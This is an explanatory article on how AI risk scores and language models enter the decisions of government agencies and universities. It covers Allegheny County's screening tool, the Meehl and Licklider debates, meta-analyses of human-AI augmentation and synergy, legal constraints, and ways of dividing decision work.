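# Human-AI collaboration in the decisions of universities and government agencies

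## What institutional decisions are and how AI enters them

In human-AI collaboration on institutional decisions, an official receives information, a draft or a recommendation from an AI system and then decides. These officials include child-protection caseworkers, benefits officers, judges, admissions readers and the academics who review research. The AI system is a decision aid because the official keeps the final decision, at least formally. Universities and government agencies often describe the result as enhanced human judgement. That claim can be tested, and researchers have been comparing human judgement with formulas since 1928.

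### What makes a decision institutional

Officials making institutional decisions apply rules written by somebody else to many people or cases, and have to give reasons. The people affected can usually appeal, and a particular official or office is responsible for the result. Someone making a private decision, such as choosing a flat, is accountable only to themselves and can act on a hunch, change the criteria halfway through and tell nobody why.

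When a teacher or neighbour reports that a child may be suffering neglect, a caseworker on a child-protection hotline either sends the report on for investigation ("screens it in") or closes it ("screens it out"). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, state law leaves this choice to the county for reports classed as general protective services. Staff there make more than 80 such decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). A needless investigation intrudes on a family, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. A judge must order any removal of a child from home, and the family can contest it in court.

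An academic who reviews a paper for a journal is in a similar position. An editor sends the manuscript to the academic, who judges it against the journal's criteria and writes a report recommending acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then makes the decision and is accountable for it, and the authors read the reasons and can ask the editor to reconsider. One reviewer may handle only a few papers a year, but a large journal or conference needs thousands of these reports.

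The volume of decisions, the duty to give reasons and officials' accountability all affect what AI assistance has to achieve. At 80 decisions a day, a fault that spoils one decision in a hundred affects almost 300 families a year. Volume also makes inconsistency visible. Before Allegheny County had a risk score, its caseworkers screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the county. (Risk here presumably means the score the later tool would have given, so the figures assume that the tool ranks cases well.) The duty to give reasons, however, counts against relying on a score alone, because a bare number gives a family little to dispute. An official can also hardly answer for a decision without having had the time and knowledge to make it.

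### Risk scores: records in, a number out

A risk score is a number that software computes from records to estimate how likely a stated outcome is for a person or case. Allegheny County's child welfare hotline has used a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool's developers used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 to look for which of about 800 pieces of administrative data, such as earlier referrals to child welfare, best predicted what happened to the children afterwards.

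The first version used more than 100 factors for each child and weighted them by logistic regression, as the county explained in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). Logistic regression multiplies each factor $x_i$ by a weight $b_i$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

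$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

The fitting procedure uses past cases to choose the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The tool turned the results into two scores from 1 to 20 for every child. One estimated the risk that the child would be living in a placement within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the risk of a new referral within two years if it did not. Caseworkers saw only the highest score on the referral.

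The county later dropped the re-referral score because a high value could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The model now estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal is an act of the authorities, not a direct measure of harm, and harm that nobody detects never enters the records used to train the model.

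Caseworkers do not always see a numeric score. When the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the software preselects an investigation. When the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it shows a low-risk label and preselects closing the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The same tool therefore provides information in some cases and something close to a recommendation in others, which researchers describe as different levels of automation. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it does not directly influence the later decisions to open a case or remove a child.

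### Language models: text in, text out

A language model is an AI system that developers train on a very large body of text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions. It can summarise, draft, answer questions and make recommendations in ordinary language. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, contrasts such generative systems with older machine learning systems, which mostly classify cases or predict outcomes. A generative model learns the patterns in its training data and produces new content with similar features.

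How this affects a decision depends on the request. If the caseworker asks for a summary of a long family file, they start from the model's selection of facts. If the reviewer asks for a draft report on a manuscript, the model supplies criticisms that the reviewer may not have formed independently. Either of them can also ask which way to decide, and will usually get an answer with fluent reasons. A summary that omits the one fact in a parent's favour can settle a case just as a recommendation can, and its influence is harder to see.

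Language models are also harder to check than risk scores. The Allegheny score has a defined target, so an analyst can compare thousands of old scores with what happened to the children. A draft review has no single right answer, and the same manuscript can produce different drafts depending on how the reviewer words the request. But a language model can work with material that a score built on administrative data leaves out, such as the caller's description of the child or the argument of a paper.

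Some AI systems take in text and output a number. At Virginia Tech, an AI reviewer has replaced one of the two human readers who used to score each applicant's essay, according to the university's *FAQs* (2025) on undergraduate admissions. The university had received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2 per cent more than the year before.

The two kinds of AI also tend to enter an institution in different ways. Allegheny County put its risk score through competitive procurement, validation, an ethical review and outside evaluation. Language models often enter without any such process. Mikalef and colleagues found public employees using commercial tools for drafting, summarising, coding and analysis, and switching between official and outside tools as convenient, a practice they call "shadow AI". Their evidence comes from interviews and case studies, so it shows that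 this happens but not how common it is. Still, the head of an agency that has approved no language model cannot assume that none has been used in the agency's decisions.

### Replacing judgement or extending it

Two texts from the early computer age set out quite different hopes for such arrangements. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked how best to combine the facts about a person into a forecast. A clinician can think the facts over and perhaps discuss them with colleagues, or a clerk can put them into a formula.

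Several of the studies Meehl reviewed came from universities, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of them. In one, Sarbin compared two forecasts of first-term grades for 162 new students at Minnesota. A clerk used an equation with two variables, school rank and an aptitude test. Experienced counsellors had the same information plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The counsellors' forecasts correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. Meehl reported no significant difference, though he later described the gap for men as significant. Either way, the counsellors' extra information did not make their forecasts more accurate than the clerk's.

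A study by Melton is closer to present-day arrangements, because some counsellors could see the equation's prediction when they made their own. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. The equation's average error was significantly smaller than theirs. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to do worse than the equation alone, though this difference was of borderline significance. The weaker counsellors improved when they could use the statistical table, and then predicted as well as the good ones. This would now be called augmentation, because the person does better with the aid than without it, but not synergy, which requires the pair to beat the aid alone as well.

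Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. He noted that nearly all of the studies forecast one of three things: success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reported on a much broader set of 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). They counted one method as better only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more.

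Grove and Meehl also addressed practitioners' common reply that they use both methods and that the two complement each other. Suppose an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, and the dean's committee predicts from the same facts that the applicant will fail. The school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Any arrangement that pairs a person with a prediction therefore needs a way to settle disagreements, and the choice should depend on which is right more often.

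The case against the clinician applies only to combining facts into a forecast. People may still supply the facts, and Grove and Meehl would readily put a nurse's description of a patient into a formula. The case also requires an outcome that somebody can later observe. The hotline caseworker is partly forecasting an outcome of that kind, but the reviewer of a paper mostly is not, because academics have no agreed later event that shows a paper deserved acceptance.

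J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who turned to computing, proposed a close partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. His evidence was a small diary study with himself as the only subject. He tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. For example, he spent hours converting figures from six experiments before he could compare them in a few seconds.

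Licklider expected the partnership to work much better than "man alone". This is a lower bar than Meehl's because it doesn't require the partnership to beat the machine alone. Licklider also conceded that machines would probably outdo people at most thinking eventually, and guessed that this might take 15 years, or 10, or 500. He described one way the partnership could fail. In some automated systems of the 1950s, the remaining operators mainly did the tasks that engineers could not feasibly automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

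Meehl expects the machine to give a better answer, and a person who changes that answer needs to show that the changes help. Licklider expects the machine to save people time and do the preparatory work for their judgement, which remains central. A risk score fits Meehl's view fairly well. A language model that collects the relevant passages from a case file fits Licklider's, but one that drafts the reviewer's criticisms does work that he reserved for people.

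### What institutions mean by "enhanced"

Official documents mostly use Licklider's vocabulary. The US General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) lists "drudge reduction" as the first priority of its early AI work, so that employees could concentrate on more valuable tasks. The US Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (McMaster, 2025) describes a strategy of using AI to "enhance decision-making" with "meaningful human oversight", but provides no measure for either. Mikalef and colleagues report that European civil servants increasingly see generative AI as a cognitive assistant that can enhance productivity and support decisions. This finding concerns perceptions, and Melton's counsellors are a reason not to assume that perceptions are accurate.

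*Beyond the "Tool" Mindset*, a planning brief for 2026 on the Council of Independent Colleges website, recommends using AI for tasks such as the first screening of applications. It promises "measurable improvements in efficiency, satisfaction, and outcomes" within 90 days but does not specify how a college would measure them.

Some institutions also say that AI will not replace people. Allegheny County writes that its tool should "support, not replace" professional judgement, and Virginia Tech writes that its model should "confirm, not replace" the human reader's score. Both statements mean that people still decide, but an institution can keep that promise while its decisions get worse.

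The Allegheny County Department of Human Services is more specific than most, listing three aims for its score: to miss fewer children who face future maltreatment, to carry out fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and to make caseworkers more consistent in their use of data. An evaluator can measure each aim with a count, but improving one count can worsen another. The easiest way to miss fewer children is to investigate more families, and caseworkers can become more consistent by all following the same wrong score.

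## Setting the standard: better than whom, and at what

If an institution says AI has "enhanced" its decisions without naming a comparator (better than whom) and an outcome (better at what), no trial result could count against the claim. When Allegheny County gives caseworkers a risk score, they might decide better than they did without it, or better than the software would alone. They might find more of the children in danger, or just get through the reports faster. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a tool can meet one without meeting another.

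### Augmentation and synergy

Let $H$ be the performance of the person alone, $A$ that of the AI alone and $T$ that of the two together, all measured on the same outcome, with higher numbers better. Augmentation and synergy then become two inequalities:

$$\text{Augmentation: } T > H \qquad\qquad \text{Synergy: } T > H \ \text{ and } \ T > A$$

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites accuracy figures from two tasks. In the first, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who could see the AI's answers 69 per cent. The combination showed augmentation, because it beat people alone by 14 points, but not synergy, because it fell 4 points short of the AI alone. In the second, identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone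 73, and the two together 90. This combination showed both augmentation and synergy, beating people alone by 9 points and the AI alone by 17.

Someone who copied every one of the AI's answers on the hotel reviews would have scored 73 per cent. That would count as 18 points of augmentation, more than the participants achieved by thinking about the answers. Augmentation therefore can't by itself show that anyone's judgement improved, because it can also come from people deferring to an AI that was more accurate than they were.

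The gap between the pair and the AI alone comes entirely from overrides:

$$T - A = \text{share of cases where an override fixed an AI error} - \text{share where an override spoiled a right answer}$$

Each participant judged 30 items, and the AI was right on 22 of them. On the hotel reviews the pair got just under 21 right, so overrides led to a net loss of a little over one correct answer per person. On the birds the pair got 27 right, a net gain of five. The gap between the pair and the person alone is likewise the share of cases where the AI's answer corrected a wrong judgement, minus the share where the person gave up a right one. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build their formal conditions for synergy from this kind of count. They record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were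 each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns.

Both groups had room to beat the AI. If people's mistakes on the hotel reviews were unrelated to the AI's, both would be wrong on about 12 per cent of reviews ($0.45 \times 0.27$), and someone who always picked the better of the two answers would score 88 per cent. The same calculation gives 95 per cent for the birds. The bird participants got most of the way to 95 per cent, but the review readers fell far short of 88. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but it fits less well with the original experiment's third task, classifying satellite images. People alone scored about 90 per cent there, far above the AI, and the AI's help made no significant difference.

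The figures come from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. The 225 participants were online crowdworkers, about 25 for each version of each task. The AI was a mock-up, and the researchers fixed its answers at 73 per cent correct but told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate. The joint scores of 69 and 90 per cent appear to come from a version that also warned people about the kinds of item on which the AI often failed. Without those warnings, people who saw the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people working alone on either task.

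### What the experiments add up to

Experiments report performance in percentages, marks or minutes, so researchers who want to pool them need a common unit. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

The factor $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.64 means that the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it. However, $g$ does not measure whether the difference matters, because a trivial gain in accuracy can produce a large $g$ when officials all perform similarly.

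In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues started from 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. On average, the combination did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of people or AI alone ($g = -0.23$, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

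The average synergy figure differed by type of task. It was −0.27 on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The creation figure is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Most official decisions, including the hotline caseworker's, are choices from a fixed set of options. Drafting a manuscript review is closer to a creation task.

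The results also differed by whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). People in the second group still did much better with the AI's help than without it, with an augmentation effect of 0.74. An agency that buys a tool better than its staff should therefore expect the staff to improve but still fall short of the tool. Campagner and colleagues found something similar in seven clinical case studies and call it a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage reduces the corrections that people would otherwise make.

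Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with an almost entirely different set of studies. From 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, they found augmentation of 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Synergy was again negative, at −0.35, but only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had measured the AI alone (54 experiments, against 451). Leaving out eight outlying experiments brought synergy to −0.20. The 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 one is more relevant to a risk score like Allegheny County's, while the 2026 one is a better starting point for judging a language model.

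The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to the question. In the 2026 analysis, augmentation was larger where the AI gave an explanation. This could be because a language model's explanation is more useful than, say, a list of highlighted words, because the larger sample made a smaller effect detectable, or because the experiments with explanations differed in some other way.

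The 2024 analysis had only four effect sizes, from three experiments, for dividing sub-tasks between people and AI. They averaged 0.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with larger augmentation ($p = 0.005$) and better results on synergy ($p = 0.031$). The synergy result is weak evidence, because the analysis tested many such features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments, which seems right.

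In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular tool. Small experiments also reported larger augmentation than big ones, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished and that 0.64 and 0.53 are somewhat too high.

The 2026 analysis also relied on AI agents to find the papers, judge their eligibility and extract the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, matched 90 per cent of the first screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes for the 30 papers it checked. These checks support the accuracy of the extracted numbers but give less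 assurance that the search found all the relevant papers.

### Whether AI alone belongs in the comparison

If an AI does better alone than with an official in charge of it, one natural conclusion is that the official should step aside. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded in 2024 that, on the outcomes researchers had measured, using either people or AI alone would have been better than using the average combination. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it repeats what they already know. In that model, if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually outperforms the two together.

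The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses the work of the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who examined possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He thinks people should insist on better decisions instead, whether humans or machines make them. His argument has some force, because a family that goes through a needless investigation gains little from knowing that a person made the mistake.

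In correspondence published as Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an anonymous referee objected to Vaccaro and colleagues that averages miss the errors that matter most. The referee wrote that algorithms already beat people on average at predicting what bail defendants will do, and that institutions keep people involved because they worry about rare and very serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and suggested that evaluators could weight each kind of error by its severity, or use augmentation as the standard in high-stakes settings.

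The first remedy, giving disasters their proper weight in the outcome, is much better. If officials are there to catch disasters, the pair should beat the AI alone on that weighted outcome, and an evaluator can check whether it does. Requiring only augmentation, meaning that the pair beats the human alone, skips that check and would pass an arrangement in which the official copies a strong AI and catches nothing. The referee's objection concerns how the outcome is measured, so it gives no reason to drop the comparison with the AI alone.

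The law can rule out letting AI decide alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to have software alone decide a matter that changes their legal position or affects them about as seriously. Even where an exception applies, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that in American administrative law, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the agency gives for it. A court may therefore overturn even a more accurate decision if the agency's reasons are inadequate.

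Some writers hold that accuracy alone would not justify full automation, even if the law allowed it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the common argument that because people decide badly, machines would be an improvement. They hold that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that an agency must not only be accurate but also give reasons that the people affected can follow, keep records that a court can review, and make clear which human is accountable. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) holds that explanation and human review would still be needed if AI became much more reliable, because they keep decisions open to challenge and revision as well as catching errors.

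Human decision-makers aren't always more accountable than AI, though. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that expert agencies are already hard for courts and the public to understand, and that AI could make their reasoning easier to inspect. More speculatively, Caputo suggests that advances in AI research may eventually allow kinds of verification that are impossible with human administrators. It is fairly easy to rerun software on last year's reports with one fact changed, which can't be done with a caseworker.

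Where law or legitimacy actually rules out using AI alone, augmentation is the right standard, because the agency can only choose between officials with the tool and officials without it. The agency should still measure how well the AI performs alone, to see how much accuracy is lost by keeping a human check. In the hotel task, the loss was 4 correct answers in every 100. An agency may well decide that reasons and accountability justify that loss, but it needs to know the size of the loss to decide sensibly.

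Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that synergy is a purely relative standard. A poor judge and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. An official who deferred to an AI that was always right would decide very well but could not achieve it, because no pair can beat such an AI. Ferrario and colleagues also note that synergy doesn't measure the size of the gain or the time, training and monitoring it requires. They would treat synergy as one piece of evidence that an arrangement is reliable, alongside others such as error rates for separate groups.

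### Which human

The comparison also needs to specify who the person is. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language-model assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles. In these cases the defendant usually hasn't responded, and court staff must check whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Sixty-six law students reviewed case files with or without the assistant. The assistant raised their accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by about a quarter. Students with the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were only 1 to 3 points and not statistically significant.

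However, the unaided students worked under different conditions from the court's attorneys. The students had just had 80 minutes of training, used an explicit checklist and could spend ten minutes on a file, while the attorneys have about four minutes and no standard checklist. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Students with the assistant might therefore look even better when compared with the court than with unaided students, but part of that improvement would come from the checklist and the extra time, which a court could introduce without buying any AI.

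An institution therefore needs at least two human baselines: its staff as they work now, and its staff with the cheapest improvement that involves no AI. Comparison with the first shows whether the AI and the changes introduced with it help overall, but only comparison with the second shows whether the AI itself helps.

### Choosing the outcome

An institution can judge decisions by at least seven outcomes, and each is easy to misread on its own.

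| Outcome | What an evaluator could count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decisions that match a later event or an agreed answer | It treats every error as equally bad |
| Harm averted | Endangered children found, unlawful judgments stopped | It leaves out the cost of needless interventions |
| Consistency | How often two officials decide the same case alike | Shared errors look the same as shared good judgement |
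| Equal treatment | Error rates for each group of people affected | Equal rates can be equally poor |
| Time | Minutes per decision, including time spent checking the AI | It also falls when officials stop checking |
| Quality of reasons | Ratings by readers who don't know whether AI helped | Fluent writing can earn marks for weak reasons |
| User satisfaction | Officials' ratings of the tool | Ratings need not follow accuracy |

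Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotline receives 1,000 reports and that 50 of them concern a child in real danger. Without a tool, caseworkers investigate 35 of the 50 and also 190 of the other 950. They are right in 795 cases, an accuracy of 79.5 per cent. With the tool, they investigate 30 of the 50 and only 95 of the others, so they are right in 885 cases and accuracy rises to 88.5 per cent. They also carry out 100 fewer investigations, but they miss five more children in danger.

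Whether this counts as an enhancement depends on how the county weighs the two kinds of error. With the tool, it misses five more endangered children and opens 95 fewer needless investigations, or 19 fewer for each additional child missed. Anyone who thinks that missing a child is worse than 19 needless investigations should reject the tool, however accurate it is. Even closing every report unread would be 95 per cent accurate. It may also matter who the five children are. Suppose that 10 of the 50 endangered children live in families about whom the county holds few records. If caseworkers used to find seven of those 10 and now find two, but still find 28 of the other 40, all of the extra harm falls on one group, and the totals do not show it.

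An accuracy figure can show little about the errors a court most needs to catch, and the Los Angeles trial provides a mild real example. One requirement was that the creditor's papers prove the debtor's last known address. Worledge and colleagues found that the assistant raised students' accuracy on it from 85 to 92 per cent, because they wrongly rejected fewer sound files. But the share of defective files they caught fell from 68 to 63 per cent, or from 13 out of 19 to 12. On another requirement, that the creditor not ask for more than the original complaint did, accuracy rose only from 90 to 91 per cent, while the share of defects caught rose from 61 to 94 per cent. There were too few defective files for either shift to be firm evidence about the assistant.

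Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, which somebody has to create for many official decisions. For the debt cases, three trained research assistants labelled each file, and the majority label served as the correct answer. The labellers agreed with one another 88 per cent of the time on the requirement about the date of the last payment. On that requirement, the students with the assistant scored 88 per cent and the assistant alone scored 87, a small difference given the uncertainty about the right answers. Where no key exists, as with the review of a manuscript, evaluators have to use other outcomes, such as consistency, time or the quality of the reasons.

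User satisfaction is the easiest outcome to collect and probably the least informative about the others. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, participants rated how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again. Warnings about the AI's weak spots did not significantly change any of these ratings, even on the woodpecker photographs where they clearly improved accuracy. Managers may be no better than users at judging performance. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

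One testable claim of enhancement is that caseworkers with the score open a tenth fewer investigations than caseworkers without it, while still referring for investigation at least as many of the children whom a judge later removes from home and doing no worse for families with few records. The county might prefer other numbers, or a better measure of harm than removal, but it should choose them before it sees any results, because almost any tool will look good on at least one of seven outcomes.

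## Choosing who does which part of the decision

Once an agency has chosen the outcomes by which to judge its decisions, it has to decide what the AI does, when it does it and what is left to the official. Institutions use at least seven arrangements, from leaving AI out to having an official approve what the AI proposes. The choice depends partly on whether the official or the AI is more accurate, but also on what information each has that the other lacks.

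### The arrangements in use

An agency can use no AI and have officials read the file, gather whatever else they need and decide. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue that too many US state leaders plan how to use AI before settling whether to use it. Amsterdam settled that question only after building a system. From April to July 2023, the city piloted Smart Check, an algorithm meant to pick out social assistance applications that needed investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did well on the measures the city had chosen. The city council still ended the project, sharing the concerns of a council representing the people most affected, which had warned about bias and the use of personal data. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's page on an investigation by MIT Technology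 Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. Doing without AI avoids such problems but leaves the old ones in place, such as the inconsistent screening in Allegheny County before it had a score.

Smart Check gave advice before the official decided. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the software used 15 pieces of data to label an application as worth investigating or not, and an enforcement employee then checked the label. Officials who see advice before deciding can look into what prompted it while the case is still open. But they may look mainly for facts that fit the label, and nobody can tell afterwards what they would have decided without it.

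When AI gives a second opinion, the official records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then confirms or changes the decision. Hospitals have tried this with diagnoses, and Virginia Tech's use of an AI score to confirm a human reader's essay score is similar. The institution gets a record of how its staff judge without AI, which it needs to find out whether their overrides help. However, the official has to do the whole job first, so this saves no time, and people may stick to an answer they have already given.

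Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended this to all other countries in January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The software directs files to officers and approves part of some straightforward applications by itself. IRCC says in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the system takes over clerical work, leaving officers more time for assessment, and never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

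That rule limits the direct harm to applicants but doesn't make the sorting neutral. An officer who knows the software did not approve a file could take that as a warning. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study, supported by immigration lawyers' experience, that found sorting affects outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. Almost nobody outside the department can see how the sorting affects those outcomes.

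The Canadian system also splits each decision into sub-tasks. According to a government answer to Parliament on openparliament.ca, the software can find that an applicant meets the requirements of the visa programme, and an officer then determines whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. If the software does not approve eligibility, an officer reviews that as well. Splitting the work lets the software and the officer each do what they do best, though the experimental evidence for this is still limited. The main weakness is that an officer who receives a file with eligibility already approved has little reason to reopen the question.

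AI software can write a draft for a person to edit. IRCC's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies* describes software that creates notes summarising basic information for officers. Similarly, an academic might ask a language model to draft a review of a manuscript. Drafts save writing time and make the format more uniform. But editors mostly correct what is on the page, so they are likely to miss facts that the draft leaves out.

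Finally, the AI can prepare an action that takes effect once an official approves it. Allegheny County's preselected investigations come close to this. This arrangement is fast and suits work in which nearly all the proposals are right. But officials who have approved hundreds of sound proposals may stop reading them.

### Levels of automation and the functions of a team

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice of action, the paper uses a ten-level scale that runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts without involving the person. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries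 out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries it out unless the person objects within a limited time.

| Arrangement | Gathering and analysing | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Official | Official | Official |
| Advice before | AI and official | Official, having seen the advice | Official |
| Second opinion after | Official, then AI | Official, twice | Official |
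| Sorting | AI or official, depending on the case | AI or official, depending on the case | AI or official, depending on the case |
| Sub-tasks | Divided | Usually official | Usually official |
| AI draft | Mostly AI | Official, starting from the AI's text | Official |
| Approval | AI | AI, if the official agrees | AI |

The ten levels do not show the order of events. Advice before a decision and a second opinion after it both belong at about level 4, yet they put the official in different positions. The scale is also better for describing an arrangement than for predicting how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique of such models, agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted research to move from artificial tasks to the problems of people who design real workplaces.

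Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, divide the work by mental function. In reasoning, the AI checks consistency and raises alternatives, while people weigh competing values and take responsibility. In memory, the AI retrieves past cases and rules, while people check the sources and add knowledge that nobody has written down. In attention, the AI scans everything without tiring, while people interpret unusual signals. A fourth function, which they call meta-coordination, covers who has the right to decide and when a case goes to someone more senior.

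This makes a useful checklist. A journal that gives reviewers AI drafts, for example, hands over part of the reasoning, though its reviewers may need help only with memory, such as finding earlier work that the manuscript overlooks. But the framework can't show that a particular division of tasks will work. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. They suggest that in loan approvals the AI could score the risks while officers decide the borderline cases. That helps only if officers judge those cases better than the AI does, and they may find the same cases just as hard.

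### What advice adds to what the official knows

Amin and colleagues give a more exact way to think about the choice. Let $Y$ be the truth about a case, such as whether a child is in danger, $H$ what the official knows and $A$ the AI's output. A signal $S$ can be either of these or both together. Its value is the most that somebody could reduce the expected loss from bad decisions by using it:

$$v(S) = L_0 - \min_{\delta}\, E\big[L(Y, \delta(S))\big]$$

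Here $L_0$ is the expected loss from the best decision somebody could make with no information about the case, $L$ measures how bad a decision is, and $\delta$ is a rule that turns the signal into a decision. An agency choosing an adviser for its staff needs the marginal value, which is what the AI adds to what the official already knows:

$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H)$$

The value an AI adds to a person's decision can differ greatly from its value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If their evidence is independent, two flags raise it to 83 per cent, so the two are useful together even though neither is much use alone. But a highly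 accurate AI adds almost nothing if it reads the same X-ray as an expert who reads it equally well. An agency that compares products only by their accuracy can therefore buy one that helps its staff less than another would.

Officials do not always make the best use of what they have. Amin and colleagues call the resulting loss a behavioural penalty, and for common measures such as squared error they prove that:

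$$\text{gain from advice} = v(A \mid H) - \text{behavioural penalty}$$

The penalty is the expected gap between the best decision, given all the information, and the one the official makes. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. Amin and colleagues focus on one source of the penalty, correlation neglect, in which people treat two pieces of evidence as independent when both rest partly on the same facts.

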